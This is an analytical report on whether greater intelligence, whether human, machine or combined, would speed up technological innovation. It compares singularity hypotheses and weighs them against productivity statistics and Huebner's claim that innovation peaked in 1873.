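# Would Greater Intelligence Speed Up or Slow Down Technological Innovation?

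## What do "intelligence amplification" and "the pace of innovation" mean?

Intelligence amplification is any lasting increase in the problem-solving ability that goes into research, whether in human minds, machines or the two combined. Many writers expect it to transform technology. The best-known example is the singularity hypothesis, a family of claims that greater-than-human intelligence would bring a break in the history of technology. People who hold it usually assume that innovation would speed up, because inventions come from minds. In the short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom judged human brain power to be arguably the main limit on how quickly civilization develops, which implies that raising that limit should speed up progress.

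Whether greater intelligence would speed up innovation depends on what kind of intelligence grows and on what "speed up" means. An economist who says that innovation has slowed and an engineer who says that it has never been faster may both be right about the same decade.

### Routes to intelligence amplification

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used "intelligence amplification" more narrowly in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He meant mainly computer networks and human-computer interfaces, which he contrasted with building a free-standing artificial intelligence (AI). The broad sense covers both, since a solved problem is equally useful to research whether a person or an AI solves it.

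Education is the oldest way to raise intelligence. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier studies) that put the gain at 5.23 IQ points from starting school a year earlier, 2.06 from an extra year of basic schooling, and 1.20 from an extra year of higher education. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The higher-education figure is the least certain because students who go on to university were cleverer to begin with. Researchers usually correct for this with a childhood test, but the test measures ability imperfectly, so some of that head start remains in the estimate. When Eriksson and colleagues allowed for that error, and for the crudeness of the adult test, the gain in one British cohort fell to 0.4 points a year. The evidence for children is firmer. *Schooling substantially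 improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) found clear gains from schooling among 6,567 children aged nine to eleven.

Health policy mostly prevents losses of cognitive ability. In *Smart Policy*, Bostrom and Roache (2009) point to limits on lead in paint and tap water, folic acid in cereals and helmet rules as measures that already protect people's ability to think.

Drugs are a weaker candidate for amplifying intelligence than their reputation suggests. Bostrom and Roache put the typical reported gain at 10–20% on some laboratory task, with little evidence that it lasts or carries over to real work. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave forty adults methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo on separate days and set them a harder task, packing a knapsack with the most valuable set of items its weight limit allowed. On the drugs, people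 worked longer and made more moves, but each move gained them less, and those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to drop below average. People found the best packing about half the time with or without the drugs. *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, a pilot trial in men, found small benefits, and only in particular abilities.

Genetic selection would work through in vitro fertilisation. A clinic calculates a polygenic score for each embryo by adding up the small effects of many gene variants, and the parents choose an embryo partly on that basis. Such scores exist for intelligence, but *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* (2024) cautions that polygenic scores are much more useful for populations than for individuals. According to *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026), which concerns breast cancer, the scores also work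 less well among family members. This matters because a couple's embryos are siblings. Any gain would also come late, because a child selected today would not begin a research career for about twenty-five years.

Brain-computer interfaces pass signals between the brain and a machine. Today they are used mainly to restore lost movement or speech. Vinge conjectured that the link might one day become so close that the user and computer together would count as superhumanly intelligent.

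Software tools amplify intelligence without changing the brain. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) treated the thinker as a trained person plus a set of tools, a language and methods of work. He imagined a writing machine, much like a word processor, that could copy passages out of old drafts. He argued that it would affect the whole process of writing more than typing speed. When rearranging a draft takes almost no effort, the writer can put thoughts down in any order and keep track of a more complicated argument.

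An autonomous AI, unlike a tool, carries out the research task itself, with a person at most setting the goal. Finally, better organisation can help many minds achieve more together, even if no single mind improves. Bostrom and Roache count e-mail and the World Wide Web among the most powerful enhancements yet developed. They put peer-reviewed journals on the same spectrum, along with the convention of criticising arguments rather than the people who make them.

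These routes differ in breadth as well as strength. Memory tricks can raise performance on a specific memorisation task by more than 1,000%, according to Bostrom and Roache, while a drug that slightly improved working memory would help with every task that relies on it. The small, broad gain may well be more useful for research, because memorising a thousand digits doesn't help a chemist choose the next experiment.

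### Faster, more numerous and better minds

*Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group post on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares improving intelligence to improving as a baker, who can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better ones. The book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence along similar lines. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot.

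The post illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the task of finding a fact on the internet. Someone working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once would be only a little faster than one. Adding people helps most when a job splits into parts that they can do in parallel, such as screening thousands of compounds, and even then they have to spend time sharing what they find. The post therefore suggests that a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can do, at least as well. The one possible exception it gives is that a group brings together varied knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system might try varied approaches in turn.

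Making minds faster or more numerous does not guarantee better thinking. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would have even one humanlike idea in a thousand years of thinking, and he evidently thought not. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is merely faster than a human one and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs in kind, though he admitted that it was hard to say what the second would be like.

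Quality is also harder to measure than number or speed. It is clear what it means to have twice as many researchers, or researchers who think twice as fast, but there is no agreed meaning for a researcher who is twice as good. IQ scores can't provide one, because they rank people against each other and have no natural zero. Treating better minds as equivalent to more minds is therefore an assumption, though possibly a harmless one.

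According to the post, Bostrom thinks a system with any one of the three forms could eventually use it to develop the other two. That may be true in the long run, but it is of limited help on the question of pace, which depends on how long that development would take.

### Four meanings of "the pace of innovation"

Suppose a single number measured the level of technology, meaning how much people can do with what they know. It starts at 100, and ten innovations arrive each year, each adding one unit.

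| Year | Level of technology | Innovations during the year | Growth rate | Change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 110 | 10 | 10.0% | – |
| 2 | 120 | 10 | 9.1% | −0.9 points |
| 3 | 130 | 10 | 8.3% | −0.8 points |

Every column after the first describes the same history. The level rises throughout, and the number of innovations a year stays flat. The growth rate (the yearly percentage increase in the level) falls because the same ten units are a smaller fraction of a larger total. People could therefore correctly report either progress or a slowdown, depending on whether they looked at the level or the growth rate.

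A constant growth rate of 10% would give 100, 110, 121 and 133.1 instead. The yearly additions rise from 10 to 11 to 12.1, and popular writing often describes such a curve as accelerating change. In the stricter sense needed in growth economics, acceleration means a rising growth rate. This series doesn't accelerate in that sense, and it always takes a little over seven years to double. Growth of 10%, then 11%, then 12% would be acceleration, giving 100, 110, 122.1 and about 136.8. After three years, this is hard to tell from steady growth by eye, but the two series diverge dramatically over longer periods.

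The number of innovations a year does not determine how fast technology grows unless the size of each innovation is also known. In the table, each innovation adds a fixed amount, so a constant number a year means a falling percentage growth rate. If each one instead made technology 1% better than it was just before, ten a year would give steady annual growth of about 10.5%. A decline in innovation could mean that people lose techniques they once had, which is rare, that they make fewer innovations, or that technology keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. Most modern arguments about a slowdown concern the last of these.

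### What the yardsticks capture and miss

No such index of technology exists, so researchers use stand-ins. Economists most often use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They calculate its growth as what remains of the growth in output after they have subtracted the contribution of extra inputs:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour's share of income × growth of labour) − (capital's share of income × growth of capital)

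If output grows by 3%, labour by 1% and capital by 3%, and labour earns two-thirds of all income, then extra labour accounts for about 0.7 points of the growth and extra capital for 1 point. The remaining 1.3 points or so are TFP growth. The measure is attractive because it covers everything that lets firms get more from the same inputs, including improvements nobody would patent, such as a better warehouse layout. But because TFP is a remainder, it also includes whatever the other terms leave out. A recession that idles half the machines in a factory can lower measured TFP, even though the technology is no worse. Free software and extra years of healthy life barely affect TFP, because they have no market price or one that doesn't reflect their value. An invention also affects TFP only after firms have put it to use, which can take decades.

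Patents measure invention more directly, and each has a date and a technical field. But patent counts are counts of legal claims, and a new toothbrush handle counts as much as the transistor unless researchers weight the patents. The counts also miss theorems, which cannot be patented, and inventions that companies keep secret. Filings rise and fall with fees and court rulings as well as with new ideas.

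Lists of major inventions avoid the toothbrush problem by excluding minor inventions, but somebody has to decide which inventions were major. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported that on four such lists the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The figures were unpublished, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but the argument that followed helps show what the lists leave out. Another participant objected that people pick out only the top layer of discoveries, and that a modern top-layer discovery rests on many more layers of work than an old one did. The original commenter thought that a scientific field has a limited supply of attention. If people will remember only about one great advance per decade, a list of great advances will show a constant rate no matter how fast the field is progressing.

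The performance of a single technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the wheat yield per hectare, is the cleanest measure because it has physical units and a growth rate that anyone can check. But it is narrow. Analysts tend to choose technologies that have improved quickly, and a technology's performance can level off because people have switched to something better. For example, the top speed of propeller aircraft stopped improving much when designers turned to jets, but aviation as a whole kept advancing.

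These measures differ in kind as well as in quality. Patents and lists count innovations, while TFP and performance series yield growth rates. As the table shows, the same history can have a flat count and a falling growth rate, so two studies that seem to disagree about the pace of innovation may have measured different things.

The subject comes down to two questions. How would the growth rate of technology change if research became more intelligent by any of these routes? And how has that rate changed so far, as schooling spread, the number of researchers multiplied and computers took over much of the routine work?

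## What does the singularity hypothesis predict about the pace of innovation?

Writers on the singularity agree that smarter minds would transform technology, but they disagree about when the pace would change. Some think it need not change until someone builds a mind that surpasses human ones. Others think progress has been speeding up for as long as technology has existed and will produce smarter minds next. A decade of slow innovation would therefore count against the second view but not the first.

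### A loop that starts with a smarter mind

The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make.

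Good's argument doesn't depend on how fast technology was growing beforehand. It also leaves open how long each round of design would take and how far each machine would improve on its designer, although the word "explosion" suggests that the rounds would follow quickly. In an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. Human invention could then stop while technology advanced rapidly, and anyone who counted only inventions by people would record a collapse. Vinge quotes Good's forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear in the twentieth century. None did, which counts against Good's estimate of how hard the machine is to build, but not against his account of what would follow.

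Vinge expected much faster progress once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include creating still more intelligent minds at shorter intervals. He drew an analogy with evolution. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can simulate possibilities in their heads instead of testing them on generations of living animals. Vinge thought a machine that ran such simulations much faster than people do would outpace them by a similar margin, and that developments people expected in a million years, if ever, might arrive within a century. The analogy works best for problems that a mind can simulate, since a chemist who doesn't know how a new compound behaves still has to make it and test it.

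Vinge also predicted that in the run-up to the singularity, automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas would spread faster. He had the impression that the time an idea took to enter the culture had already fallen from decades to about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. He based his timeline on the steady improvement in computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

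Vinge, unusually, also said what he would expect to see if no singularity were coming. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work needed to sustain the trend. People would have some very powerful machines and would probably think of the period as a golden age, but progress would end. On his account, a slowdown would count against the hypothesis, at least if it occurred in computer hardware and resulted from this failure to automate design.

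Vinge's passage on amplifying human intelligence suggests a more gradual run-up. He thought that every improvement in people's ability to find and share information was in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. Even in 1993, he wrote, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He expected this route to superhuman intelligence to be much easier than building an AI from scratch, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest problems. Of the projects he listed, the internet was advancing fastest, and he thought it might be the first to bring about the singularity. If he was right, the intelligence applied to research has been rising for decades, so it makes sense to look for the effect in existing data. If superhuman intelligence instead arrives suddenly, as Good's machine would, existing data won't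 show its effect.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's argument in three steps. He argued first that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, second that if so, there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and third that if there is, there will be superintelligence, which he suggested might be as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban.

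Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, though he thinks years would not be an unreasonable guess for the later steps. Bostrom describes a much faster scenario, in which a machine rewrites itself in ever shorter cycles and reaches radical superintelligence within weeks or hours. Both scenarios are intelligence explosions, but a government could respond to the slower one while it was happening and might not notice the faster one until it was over.

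The last of Chalmers's steps relies on what he called a proportionality thesis, that more intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered that this could fail if, for example, a 10% gain in one generation led to a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would then never exceed about 21%, however many generations followed. Chalmers regarded diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. But he thought the returns might well increase instead, because fairly small differences in human design ability seem to make a large difference to what gets designed. Alan Turing's ability led to the computer, while an average person's led to nothing of comparable importance.

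An intelligence explosion also differs from what Chalmers called a speed explosion. Suppose that processors double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

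With no physical limits, an infinite number of doublings would fit into four years. As the designers experience time, however, every doubling still takes two years of work. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode*, likewise distinguished the experience of superintelligent participants from that of human observers. This report uses the observers' perspective and measures the pace of innovation in calendar years.

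Two of Chalmers's qualifications matter for innovation. First, he noted that one ability could improve explosively while others did not. A program that keeps getting better at writing programs might not get much better at solving scientific problems. Chalmers suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion interesting, but he called the extent of this an open question. Second, he expected any enhancement of human brains that kept a biological core to be at best the first stage of the process. People with better brains might find still better enhancements, but biological tissue probably limits how fast a brain can work.

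### A trend that is already under way

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) based his forecast on history. He held that technology continues biological evolution, and that each stage of an evolutionary process supplies more capable tools for the next. He concluded that the rate of technical progress was doubling about every ten years. At that pace, people would see a century of progress, measured at the 2001 rate, in 25 years, and about 20,000 years' worth over the twenty-first century.

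Counting each decade at the pace it reaches by its end gives Kurzweil's totals. The first ten years then bring 20 years of progress, the next ten bring 40, and the next five bring another 40. If the pace rises smoothly instead, 25 years bring about 67 years of progress and a century brings just under 15,000. The forecast is enormous either way. A more serious difficulty is that a "year of progress" has no agreed unit, so nobody can check the doubling directly.

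This doubling may also not count as acceleration in the strict sense of a rising growth rate. If the yearly additions to the level of technology double every decade, the level itself soon does too, which means it grows at a constant 7.2% a year. Kurzweil made a stronger claim about computing, where he found that the growth rate itself had risen. Computer speed per dollar, he found, doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. That means annual growth of about 26%, then 41%, then 100%.

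His model of computing helps explain where the acceleration came from. He assumed that computer power is proportional to people's knowledge of how to build computers, and that computers add to this knowledge in proportion to their power. On these assumptions:

growth rate of knowledge = a constant

Kurzweil described the result as a regular Moore's Law, after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. To get the rising growth rate that he saw in the data, he had to add that spending on computers was growing exponentially too:

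growth rate of knowledge = a constant × spending on computers

In Kurzweil's model, using better computers to design better computers produced only steady growth, and the acceleration came from the rising budget. A feedback loop can produce a constant growth rate as easily as an accelerating one, although popular accounts often treat feedback loops and acceleration as the same thing.

Kurzweil expected growth during the singularity to be so fast that it would look vertical to people living through it. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. At a million times the speed, they would make a century of progress in an hour. Both figures are based on speed alone and include no gain from greater intelligence. They also assume that experiments speed up as much as thinking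 does.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil treated the merging of human and machine intelligence as central to the singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he dates it to 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold. In his account, human researchers therefore speed up by merging with machines rather than being replaced by them.

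### Three schools and a moment of fastest change

Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI, complained that people mash these ideas together into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely. Vinge represents the event horizon school, whose members expect smarter minds to make the future different in kind from anything before it. That school's strong claim is that the future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as those minds to know what they would do.

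Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. They hold that technology which improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, because intelligence produces technology. The strong claim is that each improvement would trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.9, a hundred improvements lead to 90 more, then 81, and the process dies out after about 900 further improvements. If it is 1.1, they lead to 110, then 121, and the numbers keep growing until something stops them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later treated Good's idea as a question about how fast a mind's abilities grow when it uses them to improve itself.

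The core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's Law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, she has no basis for the forecast. If there is an intelligence explosion, her forecast is too slow, because the designers will be working at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. The event horizon claim also conflicts with the intelligence explosion claim, because someone who thinks the future is absolutely unpredictable can't predict that intelligence will surge towards its physical limits.

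Taken literally, the strong event horizon claim rules out any prediction about pace, including that innovation will speed up, yet Vinge himself predicted much faster progress. The claim also does not follow from the chess example that Yudkowsky used to explain it. You would have to play as well as the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it would move, but a spectator who could not guess a single move might still have predicted that it would win. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* includes one contributor's similar argument that people could draw some simple conclusions about posthuman minds without coming close to understanding them. It may likewise be possible to predict whether such minds would innovate faster than people.

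Yudkowsky also recalled a definition from an old FAQ by the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. They defined the singularity as the time when technological development is fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He objected that the definition includes no premises to explain why development should peak, and that no conclusions follow from it.

The objection is fair, but the Extropians made explicit a point that other writers leave in the background. If technological development accelerates but technology has a ceiling, development must reach a top speed and then slow down. When it peaks depends on how speed is measured. On the simplest S-curve, the yearly additions to the level of technology are largest at the inflection point, halfway up, but the percentage growth rate falls from the start and has halved by then.

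### What a shared definition leaves out

In *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), the computer scientist Amnon Eden and his colleagues identified three recurring features of these accounts: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Vinge's account has all three. Good argued for superintelligence and only implied the other two. Kurzweil focused mostly on acceleration, and thought the change would look discontinuous only to people with present-day minds.

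The philosopher David Thorstad formulated the hypothesis more narrowly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). In his version, artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate, and they quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad rejects the hypothesis, partly because he thinks good ideas become harder to find.

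Thorstad's formulation is easier to test than the looser ones because it specifies what is supposed to grow, which is machine intelligence. Chalmers (2012) likewise defines a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence. Thorstad's version excludes Vinge's networks of people and computers, as well as technology in general. Someone could accept all of it and still wonder how quickly the new machines would produce a better battery. A prediction about innovation needs a further premise, that research speeds up roughly in line with the intelligence applied to it.

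### Four misreadings

Not every version of the singularity hypothesis requires innovation to be accelerating already, though critics sometimes assume so. Good's argument begins only once the machine exists, so it doesn't depend on acceleration before then. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that people should take the singularity very seriously, even though he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for AI and would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Kurzweil's version does require this acceleration, and Vinge's requires at least that computer hardware keep improving.

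Growth does not have to follow a smooth exponential curve either. Yudkowsky explicitly allowed for an uneven path in his strong version of the intelligence explosion. Even Kurzweil, the strongest believer in smooth curves among these writers, applied them to computing as a whole. He thought that any single method follows an S-curve, but that overall growth can continue if a new method replaces each one that levels off. He expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 at the latest and a new method to take over, as he believed had happened at least four times before.

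The singularity hypothesis can predict extremely fast but finite progress, although its name suggests that something must become infinite. *Machines of Loving Grace* traces the name to the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it has "shot off toward infinity", and identifies the function here as the rate of progress. Kurzweil, however, wrote that growth rates would remain finite, though extraordinarily large, and that there would be no mathematical rupture. Chalmers reserved infinite speed and intelligence for a "very strict" sense of the term, which he did not use in his own argument. Growth reaches infinity by a fixed date only in models where the growth rate keeps rising as the quantity that is growing gets larger, and nothing ever restrains it.

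These accounts all predict a period of very fast change, but none requires it to continue indefinitely. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* defines the process as a loop that repeats until it reaches some limit, and Yudkowsky's surge also ends at physical limits. Kurzweil thought that matter and energy could support only so much intelligence, and he expected this limit to become an issue within a couple of centuries. Chalmers noted that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy, although he thought the available energy would probably last for many generations of machines.

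### The versions compared

| Version | Decades before greater-than-human intelligence | During the transition | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No prediction | Machines design better machines, at no stated rate | People need make no more inventions |
| Vinge | Hardware keeps improving, automation reaches higher-level jobs and ideas spread faster | Change comes faster than in any earlier technical revolution | Progress is much faster, but its content is hard to foresee |
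| Kurzweil | Progress is already speeding up, although single technologies level off | Growth is finite but too fast for unenhanced people to follow | Growth continues until physical limits matter, within a couple of centuries |
| Chalmers | No prediction | Superintelligence follows human-level AI within decades, perhaps years | Science speeds up if scientific ability rises along with design ability |
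| Speed explosion | Processor speed doubles at regular intervals | Each doubling takes half as many calendar years as the last | Speed approaches its physical limits |
| Event horizon, strong claim | No prediction about pace | No prediction is possible | No prediction is possible |
| Intelligence explosion, strong claim | No prediction | Each improvement triggers more than one other, perhaps unevenly | The surge ends at physical limits |
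| Extropian inflection point | Development speeds up | Development is at its fastest | Development slows down |
| Thorstad's formulation | No prediction | Machine intelligence grows at an accelerating rate | Machines far surpass people, with no direct claim about technology |

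## Has innovation slowed down?

Kurzweil's version of the singularity hypothesis requires technological progress to have been speeding up already, so it is the easiest version to compare with history. But productivity, the broadest measure available, has grown more slowly in the US and other rich countries since the early 1970s than in the decades before. Direct counts of inventions are less consistent. One puts the peak of innovation in 1873, while another shows a wave of breakthroughs after 1980.

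### Productivity since the 1920s

American output per hour of work grew by 2.82% a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.75% from 1970 to 2006 and 0.97% from 2006 to 2016, according to *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* by the economist Robert Gordon (2018). He measured growth between years with similar unemployment, so booms and recessions explain little of the difference.

Output per hour, or labour productivity, can rise without innovation if workers have more schooling or machinery. *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016), Gordon's article for the IMF, separates these contributions from TFP growth. Schooling and capital contributed about as much in 1890–1920 and 1970–2014 as in 1920–70, when labour productivity grew faster. The difference came from TFP, which grew almost three times as fast in 1920–70 as in the other two periods. Labour productivity growth since 1970 has been close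 to its rate before 1920, so the middle of the twentieth century looks more like an exception than the norm.

The slowdown was not confined to the US, as Gordon's figures for the yearly growth of labour productivity show:

| Region | 1950–70 | 1970–96 | 1996–2006 | 2006–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.61% | 1.50% | 2.38% | 0.93% |
| Western Europe | 4.76% | 2.73% | 1.50% | 0.55% |
| Developed East Asia | 6.71% | 3.47% | 2.47% | 1.45% |

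Europe and East Asia grew unusually fast after 1950 partly because they were rebuilding after the war and adopting inventions that Americans already used. Some of their later slowdown came from the end of this catching up, and that part is weak evidence about the supply of new inventions. The American slowdown is more informative because the US had less catching up to do.

Only the US had a revival in productivity growth, and its dates vary slightly between datasets. Equitable Growth's *The pace of productivity growth and misallocation in the United States* uses the economist John Fernald's data, in which labour productivity grew by 3.3% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.48% from 1973 to 1995 and 3.38% from 1995 to 2003. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) puts business-sector labour productivity growth at 3.2% a year in 1995–2004 and 1.3% in 2004–15, and attributes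 60–65% of that drop to slower TFP growth.

Gordon argues that the earlier inventions changed more of life. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and antibiotics affected almost every home and industry. Computers and the internet transformed office work, but did less for construction, mining, transport, education or health care. He argues that most of the change in business methods had already happened by 2006. He does not claim that people had run out of things to invent, and he points out that the number of patents issued kept rising while productivity growth slowed. Schooling does not explain much of the slowdown either. By the estimates he cites, its contribution fell from 0.41 percentage points a year in 1960–80 to 0.26 in 1980–2005, far less than productivity growth fell.

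The growth rate slowed, but output per hour rose by more in an average year after 1970 than in an average year before it. If output per hour stood at 100 in 1920, Gordon's rates would put it at about 402 in 1970, 750 in 2006 and 826 in 2016. The average yearly increase was about 6 units from 1920 to 1970, nearly 10 from 1970 to 2006 and just under 8 from 2006 to 2016. The yearly increase still dropped sharply around 1970, from about 11 units to 7.

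Unmeasured benefits such as free software probably don't account for the slowdown. Gordon argued in the IMF article that official output figures left out even more before 1970, including clean running water, indoor toilets and a large fall in infant mortality from 22% in 1890. Adding the missing benefits to both periods could make the slowdown larger.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

American productivity has since recovered somewhat. TFP in private business outside farming grew by 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 0.6% from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). However, growth slowed from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025.

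US labour productivity looks stronger. It rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to official data reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is the quarter's growth converted to a yearly rate. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. This has brought it back to about its average since 1947, which is 2.1% according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

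Labour productivity has outpaced TFP largely because companies have been buying more equipment and software. Labour productivity grew 2.2% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' TFP release. About 0.9 points of that came from extra capital per hour worked and 0.4 from a more skilled workforce. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) notes that the gap between the two measures opened during a surge of investment in AI and data centres. It interprets the gap as a sign that workers have better tools but wider efficiency gains have not yet arrived.

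There is less evidence that AI is already responsible for the faster productivity growth. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a few industries accounted for most of the gains since late 2022. Industries that had adopted more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but adoption explained little of the overall shift. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) gave a more optimistic account of the trend, calling it the strongest since the revival of 1997–2005. Even so, it described AI adoption as limited and reported early benefits at only a small number of large firms outside the technology sector.

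One or two years of data are not enough to tell whether a new trend has begun. TFP growth fell five percentage points in a single year, from 3.9% in 2021 to −1.1% in 2022, according to FRED's data series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*. The difference between the strong years of 2000–07 and the weak years of 2007–19 was only 0.7 points a year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A. Productivity, output, and inputs*, and a difference that small takes many years to stand out from yearly swings.

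Statisticians also revise the figures. They first estimated labour productivity growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 0.8%, then lowered the estimate to 0.3%, then raised it back to 0.8%. The third-quarter figure may change too, because three weeks after it appeared, the government raised its estimate of economic growth for the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

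The San Francisco Fed estimated how likely it is that the US has entered a period of high productivity growth. It used a statistical model in which the economy switches between fast and slow periods, and inferred the current one from past patterns. With data to the end of 2025, the probability of a fast period was about 57% based on labour productivity, but only 21% based on total factor productivity (TFP). The result was also unclear when the economists ran the model on data ending in 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The current figures are therefore compatible with the early stage of a boom, but they would look much the same if the improvement were temporary.

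UK output per hour rose by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to News Anyway's *UK output per hour rises 2.5 per cent year on year* (2026). These figures were the first to use a new way of measuring hours worked, which also raised estimated average growth for 1997–2024 from 1.1% to 1.3% a year. Output per hour was 8.8% above its 2019 average, a rise of about 1.2% a year, so despite one good year, UK growth has been in line with its earlier trend.

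### Huebner's peak in 1873

The physicist Jonathan Huebner reached a much more drastic conclusion than Gordon. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he argued that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 and that technology was already at 85% of its economic limit, which he expected people to reach before any physical limit. For example, a canal across the continental US is physically possible, but nobody could afford to dig it.

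Huebner started with a published chronology of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans. He took the 7,198 events since the end of the Dark Ages, counted how many fell in each year and divided by world population. This rate rose until the nineteenth century and fell throughout the twentieth. He then fitted a modified bell curve to the data from 1453 to 2003:

innovation rate = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × [P^0.3078 × (year − 1832)]²)

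Here P is world population in billions, and the rate is the number of events a year per billion people. If population were constant, the formula would give an ordinary bell curve centred on 1832. Population growth distorts the curve and moves its peak to 1873.

Huebner calculated the limit of technology by multiplying the rate by population to get the number of events each year, then adding up all the years, past and future. The total is finite because the curve falls towards zero. He calculated that people had reached 85% of this total by 2004 and would reach 90% in 2018 and 95% in 2038. If 7,198 events are about 85% of the total, about 400 developments of similar importance would remain after 2038.

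This limit follows from the choice of curve, and nobody has observed it. Almost any series that rises and then starts to fall will fit some bell curve, and every bell curve implies a finite total. Adler reported in *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) that the physicist Theodore Modis also expected technological change to slow eventually, but thought it was only then at its peak rate, with as much change still to come as had already happened. That would put technology at about 50% of its eventual level instead of 85%.

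The choice of events is another weakness. Kurzweil told Adler that the list was arbitrary. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler preferred to track capabilities such as transport speed or the cost of computation, only some of which had grown exponentially. Huebner argued that a subjective list is still useful if its compilers apply the same standards throughout. But he also mentioned that 37 of the entries were about space shuttle missions, and it is hard to believe that the compilers held the nineteenth century to the same standard. Huebner expected the decline to be steeper without such entries, which may be right, but their inclusion means that the list counts events of unequal importance. In response to the suggestion that much modern progress escapes notice because machines do it, he said that an advance chroniclers don't notice is probably minor.

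Dividing by population matters even more. With world populations of roughly 1.4 billion in 1873 and 4.4 billion in 1980, Huebner's formula gives about 23 events a year at the supposed peak and about 41 in 1980. The number of innovations a year was therefore still rising long after 1873, even though the number per person fell. World population nearly quadrupled during the twentieth century, so even a chronicle with the same number of events every year would show a 73% fall per person. If people can remember only so many great advances per decade, as one commenter on Bostrom's book suggested, such a fall is almost inevitable.

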